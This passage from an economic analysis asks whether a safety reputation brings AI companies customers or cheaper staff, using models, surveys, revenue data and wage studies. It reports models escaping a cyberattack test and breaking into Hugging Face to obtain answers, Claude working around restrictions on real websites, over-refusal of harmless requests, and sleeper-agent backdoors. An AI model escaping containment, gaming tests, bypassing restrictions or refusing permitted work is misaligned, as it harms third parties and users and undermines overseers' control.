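- Each firm earns its sales, minus production costs, the costs of safety accidents, the access fee and its own safety investment.

Tsoy assumes that the provider is not liable for accidents and loses no reputation over them, because it does not fully control how firms train and use the model. Only the firms bear the losses, so the provider's only reason to invest in safety is that firms will pay higher fees for a model that causes them less trouble.

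A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here *n* is the provider's safety investment, including a baseline of 1 that every model starts with, and *k* is the firm's own. More investment can't reduce *a*. It can reduce the accident costs measured by *b*, and β determines how fast they fall. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general safety data is less useful to a travel agency than data about travel. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 100 units from the provider protect each firm only as well as 10 units of its own, but they protect every firm at once.

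Suppose there are ten firms, a unit of data costs each of them 1, and ρ is 0.5. Each firm wants as much protection as 8 units of its own data would give, and the provider charges each firm a subscription equal to half of the model's value to it. The provider will then choose an *n* of 6.25, according to Tsoy's formulas. This gives each firm the equivalent of 2.5 units, and each firm adds the other 5.5 itself.

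The industry would do better if the provider chose 25. Each firm would then need to add only 3 units, so the ten firms would save 25 in total, while the provider would spend 18.75 more. But the provider could recover only half of the firms' saving, 12.5, through higher fees, so it would lose money on the extra investment. The firms would all gain by paying the provider to do more, but they bargain separately and no one arranges a joint payment.

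With four firms or fewer, the provider in this example would invest nothing beyond the baseline. The more firms it serves, the more it earns from an improvement, and with enough of them it may invest so much that the firms add nothing. Tsoy also found that the provider invests more when it has greater bargaining power, and more when it charges for subscriptions than when it charges for each unit of text.

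In the ten-firm example, the firms make up for the provider's reluctance at greater expense, so the chatbots are no less safe. That reluctance can reduce safety when the provider has already done enough that the firms have stopped adding their own protection.

Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and lets it take business from rivals. But tougher competition leaves the firms with less profit to protect, so their total investment in safety can fall.

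The assumption that the provider bears no accident costs does not fit Anthropic, which has a reputation to lose. Tsoy also considered what would happen if the provider were liable. If a regulator only moved some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider would pass the cost on through its fees and safety would stay the same. Additional liability would increase safety if more investment could prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it would mainly make AI less profitable, and everyone might invest less. Competition between providers would lower fees but not safety, as long as firms found it difficult to switch.

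Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. The main analysis also omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. Counting that harm does not always justify more safety. Safer AI models are cheaper to use, so firms produce more with them, and the extra use can cause enough additional accidents to outweigh the benefit.

The provider in the model is insincere and has no reputation to protect, yet it may invest heavily in safety. An outsider who sees Anthropic spend money on making Claude more reliable therefore learns very little about Anthropic's motives. The provider in the model doesn't need a safety reputation because the firms know how much it has invested before they bargain. Real customers can't observe investment so easily, so they have a reason to rely on reputation.

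### How Anthropic presents safety to buyers and investors

Anthropic's information sheet, from the time of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is mainly about harms that buyers would bear. It promises "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". It also presents research on more distant dangers as useful to business. For example, Anthropic had studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase triggers hidden instructions. People who worry about losing control of AI may value this research because it shows how a model could hide dangerous behavior. Anthropic tells buyers that such a model could cause data breaches or sabotage their systems.

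The food delivery company DoorDash built a customer service tool with Claude in eight weeks. Anthropic says the model's ability to limit invented answers and prompt injection, and to detect abusive language, helped cut development time by half. If so, DoorDash benefited from safety much as it would have from any other product improvement.

Anthropic chose these examples and was unlikely to publish one from a customer who preferred a competitor. GitLab and DoorDash also praised what the model did, which is a matter of product quality. Only nCino praised the company's policies, and Permezel went on to say that the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had "blown our minds". Measuring a safety premium would require finding customers who chose Anthropic over an equally good competitor at the same price, and none of the testimonials describes such a choice.

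Anthropic was more cautious in its S-1, where it told investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract business customers and that a lapse could do disproportionate damage. The passage is a risk factor, a warning about something that could hurt the business. Companies have good reason to include many of these, since shareholders who lose money may sue over a risk the company didn't disclose. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

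A warning of this kind would be accurate whether 2% or 60% of customers had chosen Claude for its maker's reputation, so it is not evidence of how many did. The possibility of disproportionate damage also doesn't show that customers pay extra while things go well. They might pay no more for a company that calls itself careful, but be angrier when it turns out not to be.

The passage shows that by the time of the filing, Anthropic saw a commercial reason to protect its reputation. If a lapse would hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt other companies, then by Klein and Leffler's reasoning, Anthropic has a stronger selfish reason to be careful.

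The filing contains much less information for people outside the company. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the filing is about what could happen to an investment. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes it for including little on the risks to people other than investors and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

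### Where safety and product quality diverge

The argument that safety can be profitable is strongest when the same work protects both the customer and the public. For example, training a model to ignore hidden instructions protects a bank from thieves and makes it harder for an attacker to turn the bank's AI agents against others. Software that detects stolen passwords also protects both.

Customers may pay for less protection than the public needs. A bank may pay a lot to reduce a model's errors from one in 100 tasks to one in 10,000. It may not care about a further reduction from one in a billion to one in 100 billion, but the public should care a great deal if the error could cause a catastrophe.

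Some precautions make the product worse. In Tsoy's model, more investment in safety never makes an AI model less useful, because the firms have already chosen the balance they want between safety and usefulness, and extra data only helps them reach it. But a provider that guards against catastrophic misuse may impose a stricter balance than its customers would choose. The usual complaint is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. For example, a model may refuse a drug company's legitimate questions about viruses.

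Over-refusal is hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that stops 95 of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks only one in 1,000 of the others will block about 10,000 harmless ones. Customers will notice these interruptions to their work, while the filter will mostly protect people they don't know.

Data retention has caused a more direct conflict. Some business customers had zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or Claude's answers. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that Anthropic would keep both for 30 days on its most capable class of models from June 9, 2026. The change affected only these customers, since Anthropic already kept consumers' data for safety purposes. Eligible customers could keep using earlier models under their existing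 terms.

Anthropic said it required data retention because skilled attackers can divide their work among many sessions and accounts. Each request may look harmless, so software that checks one at a time and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic reported that business customers generally understood this, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required retention. The rule made attacks on anyone easier to detect, but it made the customers' own data less private.

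The rule probably lost some sales. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, and mentioned data retention as one of the problems. But Mowshowitz also listed several unpopular Claude models and an impressive one from OpenAI, so nobody can tell from the revenue figures how many sales were lost because of the rule.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement at the start of September after pushback from business customers, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would monitor business use for safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches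 it for signs of serious misuse.

More than 100 customers helped to design the system, and Anthropic said it had held discussions with a quarter of the 100 largest American companies. Anthropic does not charge for the system, so it can profit from it only by selling more of its models or keeping customers who might have left. Several customers said the system would let them use Claude for sensitive work. Safety and sales seem more compatible again, but achieving this took months of engineering.

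Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models until the new system was ready. It had said that effective detection required stored data, so the public may have lost some protection in the meantime. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system reached public beta in late November.

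The new system also gives customers more control over what happens when the software finds something. Its warnings go directly to the customer, whose staff can review them without involving Anthropic's employees. This works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's password, because the customer wants to stop the thief. But if the customer's own managers are misusing the model against other people, the warning may go to those managers.

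## Why companies choose Claude: surveys and sales figures

No published study seems to measure how much extra business Anthropic wins because customers believe it is safe. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that ask technology buyers why they chose a model, records of what companies pay for, and sales after safety failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Most of it suggests that customers choose the model that does their work best at a price they can accept. But the extra business could be worth a lot of money to Anthropic and still be too small to show up in these figures.

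### What buyers say

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published the survey result that best supports a safety premium. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), Menlo's 2024 report listed the reasons companies most often gave for moving to a new language model. "Security and safety considerations" came first at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41%. The figures total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason.

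Menlo put security and safety in one category, so a company worried about leaks of client data would have given the same answer as one worried about pandemics. The gaps between the answers are also small, and chance could easily produce a four-point difference in a survey of several hundred people. And the question covered moves to any new model, so some of the 46% may have moved to one of Anthropic's competitors.

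Buyers may also care most about safety but choose between vendors on other grounds. Airline passengers care far more about safety than about the fare, but most compare fares because they assume every airline is safe enough. If all the major AI vendors pass a bank's security review, the bank can truthfully call security its top priority and still choose on performance. In the same passage, Menlo linked Anthropic's growth to performance. Anthropic's market share had doubled from 12% to 24% as some companies switched from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had become the state of the art.

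Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers between June 30 and July 10, 2025. All were building AI applications, either at companies with at least 5,000 employees or at start-ups that had raised at least $5 million. They reported how much of their AI work ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the size of the applications. Anthropic had 32% of usage, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%.

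Menlo concluded that these companies chose models for their performance. Even when an older model became ten times cheaper, they switched to the best new one. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%.

Most of these moves were upgrades to a newer model from the same vendor. Over the previous year, 66% of respondents had made such an upgrade, 23% had not changed models and only 11% had changed vendors. A reputation for safety could therefore have attracted few customers from competitors, though it might have discouraged some of Anthropic's own customers from leaving. Menlo profits if Anthropic looks successful, so its market share estimates deserve some suspicion, but it has less obvious reason to favor performance over safety as the explanation for companies' choices.

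Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, ran a similar survey of larger companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported the answers of 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in their working systems, and 44% used Anthropic's. The executives expected OpenAI's share of spending to fall to 53% in 2026 and Anthropic's to reach 18%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

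Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. In those areas, the executives consistently cited rapid gains in capability since the second half of 2024. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced models at the time.

Trust mattered to these executives too, but there is little sign that it helped Anthropic in particular. Their trust in leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had risen since 2024. And 65% preferred to buy AI from established software suppliers when they could, with trust as one reason. Microsoft probably gained more from this trust than any young company with a reputation for caution.

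### Why the market shares disagree

Menlo's and Andreessen Horowitz's estimates differ widely. Menlo's next estimate, from late 2025, gave Anthropic 40% of business spending on models and OpenAI 27%, according to a summary by kcalhoon. Weeks later, Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI at 56%. Each firm's figures favor the company it has invested in, but there are more innocent explanations for the gap.

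Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large companies and left out AI coding-tool start-ups, which are among Claude's heaviest users. If a bank spent $6 million on OpenAI's models and $2 million on Anthropic's, and a coding start-up spent $8 million on Anthropic's, Anthropic would have about 63% of the total. A survey of large companies would count only the bank and put Anthropic's share at 25%. Wang and colleagues also warned that they had not chosen their respondents at random.

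The surveys also counted different things. Menlo's 32% in 2025 was a share of usage, which can differ from a share of spending if one vendor charges more. Neither can be compared directly with the share of companies that use a vendor at all. Yipit, a data firm, tracks about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, and Wang and colleagues cited its estimate that around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. The figures add up to more than 100% because many companies use both.

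Payment records don't depend on what people choose to tell a survey. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes a monthly AI index based on its customers' spending. The index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as a customer of an AI company if it paid that company anything during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Ramp's customers include many technology firms. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put Anthropic ahead for the first time in April 2026, with 34.4% of businesses paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI. In October the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%, according to Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

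The index counts a $20 subscription the same as a $20 million contract. Kharazian estimated that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so the other 99% largely determine the index but have little effect on sales. Kitson (2026) added in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that the data exclude large corporations that use other expense systems, such as American Express.

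### What the sales figures show

Revenue figures cover the largest customers too. Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to documents that Fortune (2026) described. It passed OpenAI for the first time in the second quarter, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion and OpenAI's was reportedly about $10 billion. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 145% to 45%, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to about 50%.

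These figures overstate the gap between the two companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) pointed out that the companies account differently for sales through cloud platforms. If a customer spends $100 on a platform that passes $70 on to the developer, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and OpenAI records $70. This difference distorts comparisons of growth much less, as long as each company makes a fairly steady share of its sales through the cloud.

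Anthropic reported in its S-1 that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. That is at least $13.4 billion of the quarter's $16.8 billion. Customers follow capability closely enough that a company can't rely on a good reputation to sell an outdated model for long.

But the 80% doesn't show why customers bought from Anthropic instead of OpenAI. It could include both a bank that chose Anthropic for its reputation in 2024 and has upgraded every few months since, and a software company that tests every new model and has no loyalty to any vendor. Some customers may not have chosen to upgrade, because Anthropic can change the default model in its own products.

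The figure also bears on the cost of restraint (C). A company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old risks a lot of money if it holds a new one back for six months. Customers would spend some of that money on older Claude models instead, but some with competitors.

There is a limit to what customers will pay for capability, though. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* examined purchases of Fable 5, an Anthropic model that Ramp considered the best on the market. In its first month, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens (small units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about half as much as Fable 5 and accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models. Ramp concluded that Fable 5's extra performance was not worth the extra cost to most businesses.

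Kitson reported that Kharazian also blamed Fable's data retention rule, but Ramp's spending data can't separate its effect from that of the price.

### OpenAI's July incident as a test of demand

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *So This Is How AIs Attack* (Montenegro and Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

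If many customers were paying for a safety reputation, some of OpenAI's business should have moved to Anthropic. The table shows the share of American businesses in Ramp's index that paid each company in the months around the incident. The June and September figures come from the monthly changes Ramp reported.

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead (points) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
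| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 | |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 (July 9) and discloses the break-in (July 21); Anthropic releases Opus 5 (July 24) |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 | First full month after the disclosure |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 | Anthropic drops its data retention rule |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 | Anthropic discloses unintended actions by Claude (October 9) |

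Anthropic's lead grew in July, but most of that month came before the disclosure. The lead grew by only 0.2 points in August and shrank in September. OpenAI's share of businesses never fell. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), which uses a second set of card payments, also puts Anthropic back in the lead in July, but it has the same timing problem.

OpenAI did even better on spending. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's revenue from business customers grew 32% between June and July. Renascence's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Fuels Revenue Surge, Overtakes Anthropic* (2026) reports that, by late August, OpenAI said this revenue had grown more than 50% since it launched GPT-5.6. It also reports that OpenAI had passed Anthropic in Ramp's data on what businesses spend to run models in their own software.

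The obvious explanation is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released twelve days before it disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that early users were delighted with it. Some thought Anthropic's Fable had greater raw intelligence but found GPT-5.6 more reliable for regular tasks. Anthropic's leaders say that safety sells because businesses value reliability, yet customers could get more reliability from the company that had just lost control of its models in a test. Customers can judge how reliable a product is in daily work without knowing how its developer runs experiments.

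Mowshowitz, who also blamed Anthropic's weak third quarter mainly on the quality of its models, called its growth of 45% in three months "not good growth", though it would be good for almost any other company. Anthropic was still adding more revenue than OpenAI, about $5.2 billion to $3.3 billion, and lost ground only because OpenAI's percentage growth was now slightly higher.

The break-in may still have cost OpenAI sales. Suppose its business revenue grew by 50% but would have grown by 60% without the break-in. OpenAI would have lost a sixteenth of the revenue it could have had, but an outsider would see only rapid growth.

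Other changes in the same weeks make the effect even harder to detect. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic released Opus 5 three days after OpenAI's disclosure. An apparent shift towards Anthropic could therefore have been a response to the new model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that both companies announced price cuts that summer. Spending per employee among the heaviest users of AI also fell by 9.7% in August, possibly because many engineers were on vacation.

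A count of paying businesses would also miss the most likely reaction, which is to move some work from one vendor to another. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 81% of large companies were using or testing three or more families of models. After the break-in, a company like this could move half of its work from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Ramp's adoption figures would not change as long as it kept paying both. Such shifts may also explain why Menlo found that few companies changed vendors in a year, while Kitson saw little loyalty in the market.

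Montenegro and Ashley predicted that the break-in would damage trust in OpenAI without reducing its sales. They wrote three days after the disclosure and cited a spending survey from around July 1, so they had no data on how customers had responded. They compared OpenAI with CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update disabled millions of computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike's standing recovered within a year, which they attributed to its openness about the cause and the changes it made afterwards.

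Businesses were worried about this kind of failure. In a survey of 933 cybersecurity decision-makers that Montenegro and Ashley's firm conducted earlier in 2026, 54% were concerned that their software vendors were adding autonomous AI agents without enough visibility or controls. But the break-in harmed Hugging Face, not OpenAI's customers, so they had less reason to leave than if OpenAI had leaked their data. The incident is a better test of whether customers will pay to prevent harm to third parties than of whether they care about safety at all.

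### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic had a smaller embarrassment on October 9, when it disclosed that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

Any disproportionate damage from this lapse, of the kind Anthropic's S-1 warned investors about, did not show in the number of customers. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic rose by 1.1 points in October, while OpenAI's share stayed level. But Kharazian found that businesses' spending on Anthropic's tokens rose by only 0.5% that month, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI's.

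Neither change probably had much to do with the disclosure. One was a large gain for Anthropic and the other a slight loss, and its lead in the index had also shrunk by 0.9 points in September, when there was no comparable news. *Anthropic* (2026), by the research firm Sacra, estimates the company's annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October, up from $65 billion in July, but doesn't show how much of this growth came after October 9.

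The two incidents also differed in ways besides the company involved. OpenAI's models broke into another firm, whose own staff caught them. Anthropic reported problems it considered minor, and some customers may have admired its honesty. A large customer that lost confidence in October might also have to wait for its contract to expire before leaving.

### Coding, distribution and price

Coding ability is the most important alternative explanation for Anthropic's sales. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October 2026 AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Menlo estimated that Claude already had 42% of the market for writing code in mid-2025, compared with 21% for OpenAI. Anthropic became known for safety and for coding during the same years, so customers who think highly of its safety will often like its coding tools too.

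Customers may also form their opinion of Anthropic's safety after they start using Claude. A programmer who likes Claude may come to think well of Anthropic. A survey would then find that Anthropic's customers rate its safety higher than OpenAI's customers do, even if safety played no part in their decision to buy Claude. The same survey might find that OpenAI's customers think especially well of OpenAI.

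Cloud distribution also brings in customers. An insurance company may choose Claude because it can add the cost to its Amazon bill. If Amazon then sells the insurer more of Anthropic's services, Anthropic's revenue will grow for reasons unrelated to its models or reputation.

Prices and customer retention can be misleading evidence of whether customers will pay more for safety. If Anthropic charges twice as much as OpenAI and keeps its customers, they may be paying for safety, for better code or to avoid switching. If Anthropic raises its price and loses customers, it may still have kept more of them than a less trusted company would have.

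Some of Anthropic's growth is hard to attribute even to product quality. When Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's index in April 2026, Ramp reported that Claude had recently gotten worse, with frequent outages, limits on use and growing dissatisfaction with its answers. Customers may have been responding to earlier improvements or to publicity from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, or they may have been loyal to a company they trusted. The adoption data can't show which of these mattered.

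SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, grew even faster than Anthropic in October. The share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Kharazian credited its coding product and a popular AI agent, and compared its rise to Anthropic's. If that comparison is right, a company can follow much of Anthropic's commercial path without relying on a reputation for safety.

### How to measure a safety premium

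A choice experiment could separate safety from the other reasons to buy. Researchers would show people who choose AI vendors for their companies perhaps ten pairs of imaginary vendors and ask them to choose one from each pair. Each description would cover the quality of the model, its price, the cloud platforms that offer it and the vendor's safety record. The researchers would vary these features at random, so that vendors with good safety records would be no more likely than others to have good models.

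A common way to analyze the answers is to give each vendor a score:

U = a × quality − b × price + s × safety.

Here *a*, *b* and *s* measure how much buyers care about each feature, and "safety" is 1 for a vendor with a clean record and 0 for one without. The probability that a buyer chooses vendor 1 over vendor 2 is then

1 / (1 + e^−(U₁ − U₂)).

The dollar value of a clean record is *s*/*b*. Suppose a price increase of $1 per million tokens lowers a vendor's score by 0.2 (*b*) and a clean record raises it by 0.1 (*s*). Buyers would pay 50 cents more per million tokens for the clean record, a safety premium of 5% on a price of $10. If two vendors had the same quality and price, the one with the clean record would win 52.5% of the time.

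The researchers should vary each kind of safety separately. They might find that buyers pay 10% more for a vendor that has never leaked a customer's data, but nothing extra for one that has turned down dangerous work. In that case, a question about safety in general, like Menlo's, could show a respectable premium even though Anthropic's restraint earned none of it.

People in an experiment may claim to care more about safety than they do when spending their company's money. A marketplace that sells many developers' models could avoid this problem by showing vendors' safety records to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves bought. Neither kind of experiment seems to have been published for business customers choosing AI vendors.

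Customer-level data from before and after an incident would be the next best evidence. The most useful customers to study already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can move work from one to the other without finding a new vendor. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both, twice as many as a year earlier. Ramp can track the daily token use of some of its customers, so it may already have much of the necessary data.

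Suppose after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's share of spending fell from 50% to 47% at companies whose security teams had formally reviewed the incident. At similar companies that had not reviewed it, OpenAI's share rose from 50% to 52%, because GPT-5.6 was popular with both groups. The estimated effect of the review would be a loss of five percentage points. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful, since companies that review incidents are probably already more cautious.

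July 2026 was a bad month for such a study. An analyst trying to avoid the effects of both the GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 releases could use only the twelve days before the disclosure and the three days after it. A programmer may have time to try another model in three days, but a bank can't change vendors that quickly. A better test would be an incident in a month with no new models or price cuts, though there have been few such months lately.

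Estimates of the premium need to be precise because even a tiny one would be worth a lot to a company of Anthropic's size. If Anthropic could have charged 1% more in the third quarter of 2026 without losing any sales, it would have earned about $168 million more, nearly all of it profit. Selling 1% more would have brought in the same revenue but less profit, because Anthropic would have had to pay for the extra computing. A 1% premium is too small to detect in either the surveys or the spending data. A single refusal would earn or protect only part of that premium, but even part of it could cover the cost of turning down a fairly large contract.

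## Whether people accept lower pay from employers they approve of

A reputation for safety could also let a company pay its staff less. A researcher who would give up $50,000 a year to work for a careful company will turn down a careless one that pays $40,000 more. Economists use the term compensating wage differential for pay that workers give up, or demand, because of a job's other features. A company with 5,000 employees like this researcher could pay them up to $250 million a year less than its rivals would have to. That saving would be part of the commercial gain from restraint (B).

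### Who sets the wage

How much the company saves depends on the pay that the last person it needs to hire will accept. In an invented example, a careful company can recruit from 100 researchers who could each earn $500,000 elsewhere. Sixty of them value its caution at $50,000 a year, and the other 40 don't care about it. If the company needs only 60 researchers, it can offer $450,000, fill every post and save $3 million a year. If it needs all 100, it has to offer $500,000 to attract the other 40. If it also pays everyone in the same job equally, it saves nothing, even though 60 of them would have worked for $450,000.

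It could still save the $3 million by paying the 60 less than their colleagues, but the 60 would have good reason to hide how much they like the company. Anthropic does not negotiate pay with individual recruits, according to Mills's (2026) *Scoop*, an Axios article about its job interviews. Its savings therefore depend on the least committed people it needs at each level of pay. It probably saved more per person when it was small and hired mostly from the AI safety community. Mills also reports that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If many are not, Anthropic may already have to pay the full market rate.

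A preference also has little effect on pay if every employer satisfies it. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives the example of men who prefer coffee in the break room and women who prefer tea. If the drinks cost employers the same, even a strong difference in taste won't contribute to a gender pay gap. Likewise, if all AI companies were equally careful, researchers could work for a careful one without giving up pay.

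*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says that after about five such messages, the other company gets sick of hearing it and soon has a team doing the same thing. If so, Anthropic gives up some of its hiring advantage each time another company copies a practice. But new hires may be inclined to give the reason their new boss suggested, and the article doesn't show whether they accepted lower pay.

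### Job offers and wage experiments

It is hard to measure how much pay workers give up for things they value in a job, because the most able people tend to get jobs that are better in every way. For example, an able biologist might get an offer of $100,000 from a company that lets its scientists publish and $110,000 from one that doesn't. A less able biologist might get only one offer, of $80,000, from another company that forbids publishing. The offers without publishing average $95,000, so the job that allows publishing seems to pay $5,000 more, even though the able biologist would have to give up $10,000 to take it.

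*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers received by postdoctoral biologists who each had several. Offers with more scope for science came with lower pay, even among jobs outside universities. This result depended heavily on comparing offers made to the same person. These biologists resemble AI researchers in their education and their choice of employers, but scientific work and publications also help people get their next job, so some of those who took less pay may have been investing in their careers.

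Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, directly tested whether an employer's good works affect the pay workers will accept. In the first of two experiments, 434 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for interpreting an image for a minute. The employer then picked a payment at random and gave the job only to people who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

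Workers who had read about the employer's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for those who hadn't. This 11% gap was only marginally significant, so it could be due to chance. The effect was much stronger among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but most of this difference disappeared among those who had read about the gifts.

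Burbano's follow-up survey suggested that these workers took the donations as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. Even a worker who cared nothing about charity would want that. An AI researcher could similarly prefer Anthropic because it seems likely to keep its promises to staff, whether or not the researcher worries about AI.

The other experiment involved 79 freelancers who bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Those who read a message saying the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $131. A few very high bids exaggerated the gap. When Burbano left out the top and bottom 2% and adjusted for differences between the applicants, the gap fell to about $33. The message also said the company hoped applicants would "support us" in being socially responsible, which some may have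 taken as a request for a discount.

An employer that people approve of can also attract more applicants at the same wage. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They randomly varied the wage and what they told more than 1,100 job seekers about the company's social responsibility. Raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour increased the application rate by about 32%, and presenting the company as socially responsible increased it by 24%.

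Advertising social responsibility also attracted people who worked faster and more accurately. To check that the messages hadn't simply motivated people to work harder, Hedblom and colleagues showed all staff the same mix of messages on the job, regardless of how they were recruited. They used a model of the workers' behavior to estimate that the socially motivated recruits cost about 25% less per unit of work. A company with at least 411 data-entry workers could recover $1 million a year spent on social responsibility, or about $2,400 per worker. A company like Anthropic could therefore pay the full market rate and still profit from its reputation, because better researchers would apply.

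### Pay at sustainable companies

The experiments covered short jobs, but Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, studied the whole Swedish private sector from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable different industries were, then compared pay in the top fifth of industries with pay in the rest. Their main analysis covered men, because military enlistment tests had measured men's cognitive and other skills.

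Men in the most sustainable industries earned about 8% less than similar men in the same occupation and year. Among people who moved between sustainable and other industries, the gap was about 5%. Within a single industry, workers at the companies with the best environmental ratings earned about 4% less than their peers.

Krueger and colleagues tested some of the most likely alternative explanations for the lower pay. Workers in sustainable industries did not have shorter hours, and their wages did not grow fast enough to make up for lower starting pay. The gap remained after more than ten years in the job. In their 2021 draft, Krueger, Metzger and Wu put the overall gap at about 10% and found that it was larger for highly skilled workers. If that is also true in AI, researchers may give up more pay than the average employee.

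Krueger and colleagues also found that companies paid higher wages in years when bad news damaged their reputation on environmental, social or governance matters. A safety scandal could similarly make an AI company's staff more expensive. The survey about industries was conducted in 2021, after the period the wage data covers, and its respondents were mostly young people from many countries. Their views may not match those of Swedish workers when they chose their jobs.

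### When good works backfire

Social responsibility can also make staff behave worse. List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 1,500 people for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the company introduced social responsibility. The increase is relative, so 124 people shirked for every 100 who would have otherwise. An earlier version of the paper reported a 20% increase among more than 3,000 workers. The work was simple online transcription, with 10% of the pay upfront, according to Quartz's *Employees at socially conscious companies are more likely to lie*.

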